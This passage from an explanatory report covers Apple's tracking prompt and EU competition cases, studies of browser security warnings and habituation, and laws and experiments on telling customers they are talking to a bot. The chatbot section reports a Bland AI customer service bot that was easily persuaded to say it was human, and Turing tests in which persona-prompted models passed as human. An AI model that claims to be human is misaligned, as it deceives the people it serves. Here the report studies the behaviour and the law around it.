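The researchers estimate that replacing typical American banners with the best possible design would gain each user only $0.60 a week, and that a single choice in the browser would gain $3.70 more than that design, even if users understood it well. The dollar values depend on how one prices a few idle seconds, but the ranking is plausible because a better banner still interrupts people. A later version of the study, Lin (2026), adds a survey in which Europeans held similar attitudes to privacy and preferences about banners.

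### How Apple's prompt works

Apple's prompt asks users whether to let an app track their activity "across other companies' apps and websites". It has two buttons of the same size, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". The app's developer can add a sentence or two of explanation but can't change the question, hide a button or preselect an answer. No law required the prompt. Apple could impose it because developers depend on the App Store.

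An iPhone partly enforces its user's refusal to be tracked. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets different companies recognise the same device. If the user doesn't allow tracking, the phone withholds the code from the app. *Show me the Money* (Ayala-Gómez, Horppu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a game company that buys advertisements can then no longer match each new player to the advertisement that brought them in, so it has to estimate from grouped data which campaigns earned money. A website visitor who clicks "Decline" has no similar protection and must trust the site to pass on the answer and the advertisers to respect it.

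Estimates of how many people allow tracking vary widely. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) gives 11% to 15% for the period after launch. The advertising analytics company AppsFlyer reported at least 41% in its early data. Adjust, another analytics company, reported an industry average of 38% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier.

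Much of the gap is probably due to differences in which users are counted. Some users never see the prompt, either because they have set their phone to refuse all tracking requests or because the app doesn't ask. If 600 of an app's 1,000 users never see the prompt and 160 of the other 400 allow tracking, the opt-in rate is 40% of those asked but 16% of all users. The mix of apps also matters, since people may trust a favourite game more than an app they have just installed. Some developers also show their own screen before the prompt to persuade users to choose "Allow". Even so, all these estimates are below half.

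### What happened to tracking and to revenue

Apple's change made one method of tracking much harder but didn't end tracking. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the new rules. Apps could no longer collect the advertising identifier without permission, which made tracking harder, particularly for smaller data brokers. But the apps contained about as many pieces of tracking software as before. Many still collected device details that can be combined to single out a phone, such as its model and settings. This technique is called fingerprinting. The researchers found some apps using it to create a shared identifier, in breach of Apple's rules.

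"Ask App Not to Track" is therefore accurate wording, because the phone can enforce the request for the identifier but not for every other tracking method. Apple's definition of tracking also excludes what a company learns about people within its own apps, so large companies with many services can still build detailed profiles. A user who thinks the prompt offers to stop all data collection has misunderstood it.

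The effect on revenue is harder to measure. Meta, which had campaigned against the prompt, told investors in early 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year. This was the company's own estimate, and other things were also hurting its business. Few apps started charging upfront to replace lost advertising income. PPC Land reports that a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, which used apps on Google Play for comparison, found that the prompt raised an app's likelihood of charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, or about 7 apps in 10,000. Developers may still have lost a lot of revenue, since they could have accepted lower earnings, cut costs or sold extras inside the app.

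Small firms probably suffered more than large ones. A large company can learn about its customers from its own services, while a small one has to rely on data that others collect. Farronato and colleagues cite two 2024 studies suggesting that smaller firms gain more from additional user data. The French competition authority also concluded that Apple had put smaller publishers at a disadvantage, though it objected to how Apple designed the system, not to asking users for consent.

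### The competition cases

European competition authorities object mainly that Apple treats itself better than its competitors. Apple also sells advertising, but it doesn't show the ATT prompt for its own ads because they use data from its own services, which its definition of tracking doesn't cover. Where it does ask for consent, it uses a different screen. The German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has taken the preliminary view that this may be unlawful self-preferencing.

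The German authority also compared the two prompts and, according to PPC Land, thought that the ATT prompt steered people towards refusing while Apple's own prompt steered them towards agreeing. The prompt for other companies had a warning hand symbol and used the word "tracking", while Apple's used "personalised advertising". The writer Nick Heer, quoted in Tsai's *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026), points out that "Ask App Not to Track" comes first on the ATT prompt, but the option to turn off personalised advertisements comes last on Apple's. By the standards applied to cookie banners, even a prompt with two buttons of equal size isn't fully neutral.

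Authorities also dislike that users may have to agree twice. European apps often need consent under data protection law as well as under Apple's rules, so they show their own banner and then Apple's prompt.

France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. In December of that year, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) announced a fine of €98.6 million for abuse of a dominant position. Germany ended its case in August 2026 without a fine or a formal finding that Apple had broken the law. Instead, Apple agreed to binding changes, which a trustee will monitor for seven years (Reuters, *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*, 2026). Apple will remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking" from its prompt. Developers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why users should consent, and they may combine Apple's prompt with their own. Apple has four months from receiving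 the decision to make the changes, so the deadline is around mid-December 2026.

Poland followed with its own binding decision on 19 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition authority investigation into Apple over alleged abuse of a dominant position*. PAP's *UOKiK interweniował w sprawie Apple'a* (2026) reports that Apple has two months to introduce neutral messages there. A Romanian case was still open in August. Belfiore (2026), in *En Europe, Apple va revoir son anti tracker pour iOS*, expects the German changes to reach nearly the whole EU. PPC Land, however, reports that the German commitments cover only users whose devices and billing addresses are in Germany, though they may influence the design elsewhere.

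Apple maintains that its rules comply with competition law and give people more privacy than the law requires. After Poland opened its case, the company blamed the "data tracking industry" and warned that "intense pressure could force us to withdraw this feature" in Europe, as quoted in iphonewalle's *Apple Faces Polish Antitrust Probe Over App Tracking Transparency* (2025). Neither side is neutral about users' choices, because both have money at stake. ZAW (2026), the German advertising federation and one of the complainants, already sees a basis for damages claims, and Apple has a growing advertising business of its own. German data protection authorities like the prompt as policy but don't consider it legally necessary.

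### Why the two prompts get different answers

Whoever writes a cookie banner usually profits when users accept, while Apple generally gets no share of the advertising revenue that apps earn. This difference affects the wording. In the French experiment, labels that mentioned tracking cut acceptance from 83% to 53%, a larger effect than any other single change to the banner. On Apple's prompt, 38% of users allow tracking. If the figures were directly comparable, wording would account for 30 of the 45 points between 83% and 38%. The comparison is rough because the experiment studied French shoppers, while Apple's figure covers app users in many countries.

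Germany will soon provide a better test, when the word "tracking" disappears from the prompt there. If opt-in rates then rise in Germany but not in countries that keep the old prompt, the wording was responsible for part of the difference. The test will be imperfect because developers will get more room to persuade people at the same time. Andreas Mundt, the head of the German authority, has said that higher consent rates are not its aim, so a rise would not in itself show that the new prompt was better.

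Apple's prompt makes refusing as easy as accepting, which helps explain why it gets more refusals than the many cookie banners that hide the "reject" button. But most people still accept on banners that make both choices equally easy, so ease of refusal can't be the main reason most iPhone users refuse tracking.

Technical enforcement probably has little effect on what users click. Few users know what an advertising identifier is, and the survey on the German shopping site found that people were unsure what "Decline" does even on an ordinary banner. Enforcement matters after the click, because a refusal doesn't protect users if the website ignores it, however well the banner is designed.

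The number of requests may matter too. An app can normally show Apple's prompt only once, while people meet a new banner on each new website. Farronato and colleagues showed half of their participants banners at most every ten minutes and the rest at most every hour, and found no significant difference in their choices. But a week of fewer banners is unlikely to undo a habit formed over years. The French results from the third shop, and the many people who said they accepted out of habit, suggest that past banners do influence later answers. Research on browser security warnings has measured this habituation more directly.

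## Browser security warnings

Like a cookie banner, a browser security warning interrupts people on their way to a page they want to see. Researchers can judge responses to security warnings more easily because the safe response is nearly always to leave the page. Browser makers have counted how many people leave, across millions of real warnings, and other researchers have tracked how attention to warnings fades over days and weeks.

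### What the warnings mean

A malware warning means that a site may infect the computer with harmful software. A phishing warning means that a site probably imitates a trusted one, such as a bank, to steal passwords. In both cases the safe action is to close the page. Chrome and Firefox rely on Google's list of dangerous sites for these warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the list's rate of false alarms as negligible.

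A certificate warning is harder to interpret. A certificate is a digital document that proves a website's identity, and the browser warns the user when it can't verify one. Someone on the network, such as an airport's Wi-Fi, may be impersonating the site to read what the user sends. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) explain in *Improving SSL Warnings* that the threat comes from the connection, not the site (SSL is the technology that secures the connection). A bank's good reputation therefore doesn't make it safe to ignore the warning. A warning on a bank's site is especially worrying because banks rarely make mistakes with their certificates. Many other site owners do, and the browser usually can't tell a mistake from an attack. Leaving the site is still safe, but often unnecessary.

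### The early laboratory studies

In the 2000s, laboratory studies suggested that most people ignored certificate warnings. Dhamija and colleagues found in 2006 that 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through one without reading it, and only one participant could later recall its message. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) asked 100 people to look up information online and showed them a certificate warning during the task. According to Akhawe and Felt's summary, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 went past the warning to reach their bank's website, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a newer design. The rates were 5 to 10 percentage points higher on a university library's site.

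Some phishing warnings did much better. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) told 60 people that the study was about online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, then checked their email and found a fake message about the order. Nearly all of them clicked its link. All 20 Firefox users then saw a warning box on top of a dimmed copy of the fake site, and none entered their details. Of the 20 people in the group with Internet Explorer's full-page warning, nine entered theirs. A small Internet Explorer pop-up that offered no choices did not help. Nine of ten people entered their details, the same as in a group of ten with no warning. The pop-up could take five seconds to appear, and typing dismissed it, so six of the ten missed it at least once.

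Of the people who saw an active warning (Firefox's box or Internet Explorer's full page), 79% heeded it. The two browsers' results may have differed because Internet Explorer used a similar screen for certificate errors. Half of Internet Explorer users said they had seen the phishing warning before, compared with a fifth of Firefox users, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. The groups were small, and participants used the browser they already had, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

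Some people acted safely without understanding why. About a third of those who heeded the warning thought leaving would cancel their order, because they still believed the email was genuine. Two people were protected even though they closed the warning four or five times without reading it and concluded that the site was broken.

The certificate studies probably exaggerated how often people ignore warnings, because participants had a task to finish and little reason to fear an attack. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiment, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants went past a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords did. Survey experiments tend to have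 the opposite bias and make notices look more effective than they are.

### What people do with real warnings

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by recording how ordinary users responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table gives the click-through rates, the share of warnings that users bypassed.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
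|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People obeyed five of the six warnings most of the time. This is strong evidence against the belief that everyone ignores warnings, because the users faced their own risks and had no researcher watching them. The data came only from people who shared usage statistics with the browser makers. Akhawe and Felt suspected that such people might be more willing than average to click through, so the data may understate how often people obey warnings. The figure for Firefox's certificate warning is less reliable because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings in a pre-release version.

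People can obey a warning without taking much interest in it. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. Technical skill didn't guarantee caution either. Linux users, who are probably more skilled than average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing.

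Part of the gap between the two browsers' bypass rates for certificate warnings comes from how often each browser repeated a warning. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warning. This person would bypass one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). Chrome also didn't let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal. Akhawe and Felt estimate that leaving those warnings out of the table could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

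The design of the warnings also mattered. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) tested six experimental certificate warnings in Chrome. According to the summary by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, design accounted for a third to a half of the difference between Chrome and Firefox. Showing a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome raised the share of warnings that people obeyed to 44%.

### Chrome's new certificate warning

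Google then redesigned the whole warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues first rewrote the text. The old version referred to "a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted" by the operating system. The new headline was "Your connection is not private", and one sentence below it explained that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The rewrite lowered the required reading level from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade. Users could click "Advanced" for the technical explanation.

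The researchers next changed the layout. The old warning gave leaving and proceeding equal prominence. In the new one, a bright blue button took the user back to safety, while the option to proceed was a grey text link that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". They call this use of visual cues to promote a recommended action "opinionated design".

Short online surveys with 7,537 answers were used to test comprehension. Respondents saw the new text, the old Chrome text or another browser's text, all in the same plain layout. One question asked whether ignoring the error while checking email might let malware onto their computer or let a hacker read their email. The correct answer, that a hacker might read their email, was chosen by 49.2% of those who saw the new text and 37.7% of those who saw the old Chrome text, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

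Respondents also had to say what a hacker might see if someone ignored the error on Bank of America's website. With either Chrome text, only 18% chose the correct answer, bank statements. With the new text, 65% chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. Respondents realised that an attack was more likely on a banking site than on a film site whichever text they saw, so this can't be attributed to the new wording.

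The researchers then randomly showed users of pre-release versions of Chrome one of four warnings. The table shows how often people obeyed each one.

| Text | Design | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone added 1.2 points, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 4,000 warnings in each group. The new text also made the button for proceeding slightly larger, which might have hidden a small benefit. The new design added another 26 points. It introduced the blue button and the hidden link together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Other experiments cited in the paper suggest that extra steps before proceeding raise adherence by 2% to 15%.

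After Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% about four months later. These figures come from a before-and-after comparison, which can mislead, but they closely match the randomised result.

Behaviour improved a great deal while understanding barely changed. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues considered comprehension more important than obedience and would have chosen it if they could have only one. The surveys tested only the text, so the finished screen might have conveyed a little more. But the field experiment shows that a notice can change behaviour without teaching people much, provided its designer knows what they should do and makes it easy.

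The method closely resembles a cookie banner that hides "reject all" behind another screen. Whether it is a dark pattern depends mostly on whether users would, on reflection, want the easier option. Most people would want to escape an attack, but someone facing a false alarm might reasonably want to continue. The researchers worried that some users wouldn't find the link or would switch browsers in frustration. They had no direct way to count those users, but they saw no complaints in Chrome's help centre about a missing link.

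### How quickly attention fades

Akhawe and Felt's data provide slight evidence of habituation. The most common certificate error in Chrome, an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of warnings, and people went past it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and people went past those 57.4% of the time. People also decided to proceed faster for the common error, with about half taking under 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But the common error might occur more often on sites that people know to be harmless. Akhawe and Felt doubt this explanation because the type of error made little difference in Firefox. However, their Firefox figures cover only people who had already clicked twice to get past the warning, so they don't rule it out.

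Brain imaging measures the loss of attention more directly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning, and fell further with later exposures.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people over five days. Each day they lay in a scanner and rated the severity of 40 security warnings, each shown four times among pictures of ordinary software. An eye tracker counted fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

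Attention partly recovered overnight. Within a day, each repetition reduced the count by about 0.25 fixations, or about 0.76 over three repetitions. The count rose by an average of 0.37 overnight, roughly half the loss, and the remaining loss accumulated during the week. The setting was artificial, since people don't normally see 160 warnings in half an hour, and looking at a warning less doesn't necessarily mean ignoring its advice.

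For that reason, Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. It used permission warnings on the students' own Android phones instead of browser warnings. Each weekday, the students had to download and rate three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a screen listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to reject any app whose permissions would let it charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and quizzed them on these rules.

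At first the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design rejected only 55%. They had known the rules from the start, so lack of knowledge can't explain the decline. Habituation is a likely cause, but the students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rules. They were more cautious after a break of at least a day, though that result is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that a break can't make people less cautious.

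Adherence to real certificate warnings fell much less. For Chrome's new warning, it hardly fell in four months, probably because most users saw at most one a month, whereas the students saw nearly five permission warnings a day. Chatbots that repeat a reminder and AI agents that keep asking for permission may interrupt users at a rate closer to what the students experienced.

### Changing the look of a warning

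One remedy is a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time. In the app store, another group of students saw 16 variations, with different colours, symbols and animations. Their rejection rate fell from 87% to 76%, which was still 21 points above the final rate of the group with a fixed design. In the scanner, fixations fell about a third more slowly for polymorphic warnings than for fixed ones. Changing the appearance did not improve overnight recovery.

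This is good evidence that variety helps for three weeks, but it doesn't establish that people would keep paying attention to varied warnings, or tolerate animated ones, for years. Varying a warning's appearance also conflicts with the design aim of making serious warnings instantly recognisable.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. Android users receive nearly 26 notifications a day on average, according to a study cited by Vance and colleagues, and most need no action. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (*The Fog of Warnings*, 2019) found that people who had got used to a frequent notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and obeyed it less. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and the researchers attribute it to this similarity rather than to general tiredness.

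A follow-up by the same researchers, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), added two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It reports that making warnings look different from notifications, or requiring a different response to them, can reduce the spread. Being able to tell the two apart may not be enough, since the process is unconscious. Egelman and colleagues had seen something similar when Internet Explorer users mistook a phishing warning for a familiar certificate error. Much the same team ran all the imaging and app-store studies, so the results do not independently confirm one another.

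### Fewer false alarms

People sometimes have good reason to ignore a warning. Akhawe and Felt cite research that found 20% of the thousand most popular sites with secure connections triggered a false certificate warning because their owners had configured them badly. One participant in a study by Egelman and colleagues ignored the phishing warning because every similar warning had been a false alarm.

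False alarms also make the success of Chrome's redesign harder to judge. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 certificate warnings involve a real attack, and that people respond to real and false warnings alike. These numbers are invented because Google's data couldn't separate the two. Raising obedience from 37% to 62% would make people leave 250 more pages, but only two or three of those pages would involve an attack. The change could still be worthwhile, since a stolen bank password does much more harm than a missed page. But a browser that didn't show the other 247 or so false warnings would be better still.

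Browsers can sometimes protect people without asking them anything. In 2013, when a reputable site loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address, Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed the rest of the page, while Chrome replaced the whole page with a malware warning. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users often disbelieved warnings about sites they trusted. This could explain why the click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, while Firefox's stayed within one percentage point of its average. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) examined browsing history as one reason Chrome users clicked through malware warnings.

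Browsers can also show fewer warnings by remembering a user's earlier decision, but the user can then keep visiting, without a warning, a site they may have trusted by mistake. Akhawe and Felt recommend that designers who plan a new warning first estimate how often it will appear. In slides about the Chrome redesign, Felt put "Warn only when under attack" at the top of a list of remaining work, ahead of getting users to understand warnings and follow their advice.

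## Telling customers they are talking to a bot

Telling customers that they are talking to a bot can inform only those who might otherwise take it for a person. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many people would make that mistake in typed conversation. When people learn that they are dealing with a bot, they often buy less from it or cooperate less with it, so the disclosure does have an effect, but it may leave users worse off.

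### How often people mistake AI for a person

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was human. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56%. GPT-4o, without the persona, reached 21%, no better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s (23%). The instructions may therefore matter as much as the model, and any company can give its helpdesk bot a name and a personality.

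*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish test in which the researchers expected their language and culture to make it harder for a bot to pass as human. In 36 games, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from about 32% to 63%, but even at 63%, many people would be fooled.

People are better at recognizing a bot when they have more time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant misidentified GPT-4. But participants needed more than five minutes, and few customers with a question about a refund would spend that long working out whether they are talking to a bot. GPT-4 is also much older than the models companies use now.

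Bots were still easier to spot by voice in early 2026. None of the speech-to-speech systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed as human, partly because their voices didn't sound natural enough. Younger people were better than older people at spotting the machines.

All these judges knew that they might be talking to a machine and were trying to catch it. A customer who answers the phone isn't checking for one, so mistakes could be more common in practice than in the tests. But people who open a chatbot on purpose hardly ever mistake it for a human. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% of participants who saw no label knew that they had talked to an AI, so the label told almost nobody anything new, although 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. Disclosure is therefore most needed where people expect a human, such as on the phone or in a helpdesk chat that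 employees used to answer.

### What the EU requires

The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. It falls on providers, the companies that develop such a system or put it on the market under their own name. The duty does not apply if, in the circumstances, the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

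Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of 20 July 2026, the "obvious" exception applies only when there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. It isn't enough that everyone has heard of chatbots. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but a chatbot on a public helpdesk doesn't. Providers can't rely on the exception if their system is open to children, elderly people or others who may find it harder to recognise a machine.

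This strict reading protects people who would be fooled, but it also requires most chatbots open to the public to display a notice, even when nearly all their users already know they are talking to a bot. The Commission is aware of the risk of "banner blindness" and asks for notices proportionate to the context, but a company that fears a fine will probably show the notice everywhere.

Providers may choose how to disclose that a customer is talking to a bot. The Commission accepts a banner such as "You are interacting with an AI system", a greeting in which the chatbot identifies itself, or a spoken statement at the start of a call. It rejects a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, which fits the evidence that almost nobody opens the terms. It also considers it insufficient to call the bot an "assistant", embed a hidden watermark, play a musical tone or state that "this system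 uses LLMs".

The notice must come no later than the start of the interaction. One prominent notice at the start of a session is usually enough, but riskier uses such as companion chatbots are likely to need reminders. The system must also identify itself as an AI whenever someone asks. An AI agent that phones a restaurant to book a table must tell the staff that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If a human employee reviews and sends an AI-drafted reply, the company does not have to tell the customer about the AI.

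### California, Maine and other states

California's law on bots took effect in July 2019, before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, and is much narrower than the European rule. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is also to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. A company that discloses the bot is not liable.

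A sales bot that passes for human but describes its product truthfully may therefore comply with this law. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) adds that the required intentions may often be hard to prove.

Maine's 2025 law applies regardless of a company's intent. Under the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025), a company that uses a chatbot in trade must clearly notify consumers if a reasonable consumer might otherwise believe they were dealing with a human. Nobody has to prove that the bot misled anyone, according to DLA Piper. Maine doesn't specify when the notice must appear, as Wiley Connect points out, whereas New Jersey requires it at the start.

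| Law | When the duty applies | When the notice is due |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Any AI that interacts directly with people, unless this is obvious | By the first interaction |
| California, 2019 | Bots meant to mislead people about their identity and message, for a sale or a vote | Not specified |
| Maine, 2025 | Bots in trade that could pass for human | Not specified |
| New Jersey | Bots that sell or advertise goods or real estate | At the start |
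| Utah, ordinary sales | A customer clearly asks | On request |

Utah's rule spares people a notice they don't need, but only those who already suspect a bot will ask. The rule also works only if the bot answers honestly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes a customer service bot from Bland AI that, while playing a caller from a dermatologist's office, was easily persuaded to say it was human.

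The bill AB 410 would have extended California's law to every autonomous bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that requiring harmless bots to identify themselves would violate freedom of speech. A legislative committee thought this debatable, because the bill let bots talk about anything as long as they identified themselves. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, but it stalled in committee in August 2025 (LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025)).

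### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks Article 50(1) risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (smaller companies face the lower of the two). No case under the provision appears to be public yet. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but about safety incidents rather than chatbot disclosure.

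Some countries weren't ready to enforce the rules. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for supervision, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). When the duty took effect in August, Denmark still had no national supervisor to receive complaints (B.T., *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026). The EU's AI Office can act against companies that build a chatbot on their own general-purpose model, which covers the best-known chatbots but not most companies' helpdesk bots.

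California's 2019 law doesn't let customers sue. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under unfair competition law (Perkins Coie, *I Am Robot*, 2019), but seems never to have brought a prominent case. State attorneys general have mostly policed AI products under older laws against deceptive business practices (PYMNTS, *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws*, 2026).

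### The sales calls of 2019

The best-known experiment on bot disclosure predates modern language models. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to receive a sales call from a human or a voice bot. The calls offered a loan and followed a tight script, which suited the technology of the time. The bots either never said they were bots or said so before the conversation, after it, or only after the customer had decided on the loan.

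The undisclosed bot sold as much as the company's proficient salespeople and four times as much as its inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by 79.7%. Customers ended these calls much sooner and saw the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its script and voice were the same. Sales fell less when the disclosure came later, and customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly.

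A drop of that size is larger than any effect of wording or layout on cookie banners with two plain buttons. But it measures the company's loss, and nobody checked whether the customers who took the loan were better off for it. Some of those who hung up may have avoided a debt they would have regretted. The disclosure also made it easier to hang up, because doing so to a person feels rude, and customers who think a bot is human can stay on the line out of politeness.

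More recent field evidence is less direct but suggests that people have become more willing to talk to machines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied 70,000 job applicants whom a recruitment company randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent based on a language model, or a choice between the two. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI rated the experience about as highly as those interviewed by a human, and received 12% more job offers from the human recruiters who made the decisions. About 5% ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine.

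These applicants knew when they were talking to an AI, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved if they hadn't known. They also wanted something from the call, unlike most people who receive an unexpected loan offer. Still, we can't assume that disclosure reduces a modern voice agent's success by 80%.

### Cooperating with a known bot

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) also measured the benefit to users. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, nearly 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose each round whether to cooperate. Both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse, but a player who refuses while the other cooperates earns the most.

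Some participants played with a human and others with a bot, and in each group the researchers told some people the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. This separates the effect of how the partner plays from the effect of whether people believe it is a bot. People cooperated more with bots they took for humans than with real humans. Once they knew the partner was a bot, that advantage disappeared, and many rounds of cooperative play by the bot didn't restore it. Here disclosure did leave users worse off, because they earned less than they could have.

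The bots of 2019 used game-playing algorithms, but people have since reacted similarly to language models. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play several two-player games. Participants became less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding in place of their human partner, but not when they were unsure whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding.

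Another experiment had more hopeful long-run results. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 975 people chose between human partners and bots based on a language model. The bots were more generous than the humans. When the bots' identity was hidden, people didn't favour them, because they credited some of the bots' good behaviour to humans and blamed bots for some of the humans' bad behaviour. Disclosure made people avoid the bots at first, but they then learned which kind of partner treated them better and gradually came to choose bots more often than humans.

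This contradicts the finding that people never get over their bias. One likely reason is that participants in the later experiment could compare several partners of both kinds, while those in the prisoner's dilemma knew only one. Customers seldom get such clear feedback. Someone who phones a bank twice a year may never learn whether its bot gives better answers than its staff. But the result undermines the idea that hiding a bot's identity is the best way to overcome prejudice against it, since people can't learn to trust bots if they don't know they are talking to them.

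### Whether people feel heard

Disclosure might harm users more when they are talking about their troubles. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives. Each person received a reply written by an AI or a human and labelled, sometimes falsely, as coming from one or the other. AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones did. Independent raters found that the AI concentrated on emotional support, while humans gave more practical advice. But people felt less heard when the reply was labelled as coming from an AI, regardless of who had written it.

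Later studies have repeatedly found the same pattern. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants were shown AI-written replies attributed to either a human or an AI. They found the supposedly human replies more empathetic and supportive. The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants also rated a "human" reply lower if they suspected AI had helped to write it.

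The AI label may not take away a real benefit. Part of feeling heard is believing that somebody has listened, and a person who believes this because a bot's reply was labeled as human is mistaken. "I feel for you" means something different from a person than from a program, so people who discount it when it comes from a program aren't necessarily prejudiced. But a lonely person may have nobody else to talk to late at night, and a reply that comforts them a little less is a real loss.

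Hiding the AI wouldn't preserve that comfort for long, though. People give lower ratings when they merely suspect AI, and their suspicion will grow as they discover that messages they thought were human came from AI. Honest human correspondents would then get lower ratings because others hid their use of AI. People already lose some trust when they admit to using AI in their work, which gives them a reason to hide it and makes the problem worse.

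### Why companies might disclose late or faintly

A company that loses sales through disclosure has a motive to make the notice easy to miss. Suppose that a silent bot sells to 200 of every 1,000 people it calls, and that each sale earns $50. If honesty cuts sales by 79.7%, as in 2019, the company loses 159 sales, or about $8,000. The rates and the profit are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on enforcement:

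1,000 calls × $2,500 = $2.5 million in possible fines

$8,000 ÷ $2.5 million ≈ 0.3%

If each call counted as a separate violation at California's maximum rate, a chance of about 1 in 300 of paying the full fine would cancel a company's gain from not disclosing its bot. Without a realistic chance of a case, the company makes more money by not disclosing. Disclosure would probably lose fewer sales with a modern bot, which weakens the motive to hide it but doesn't remove it.

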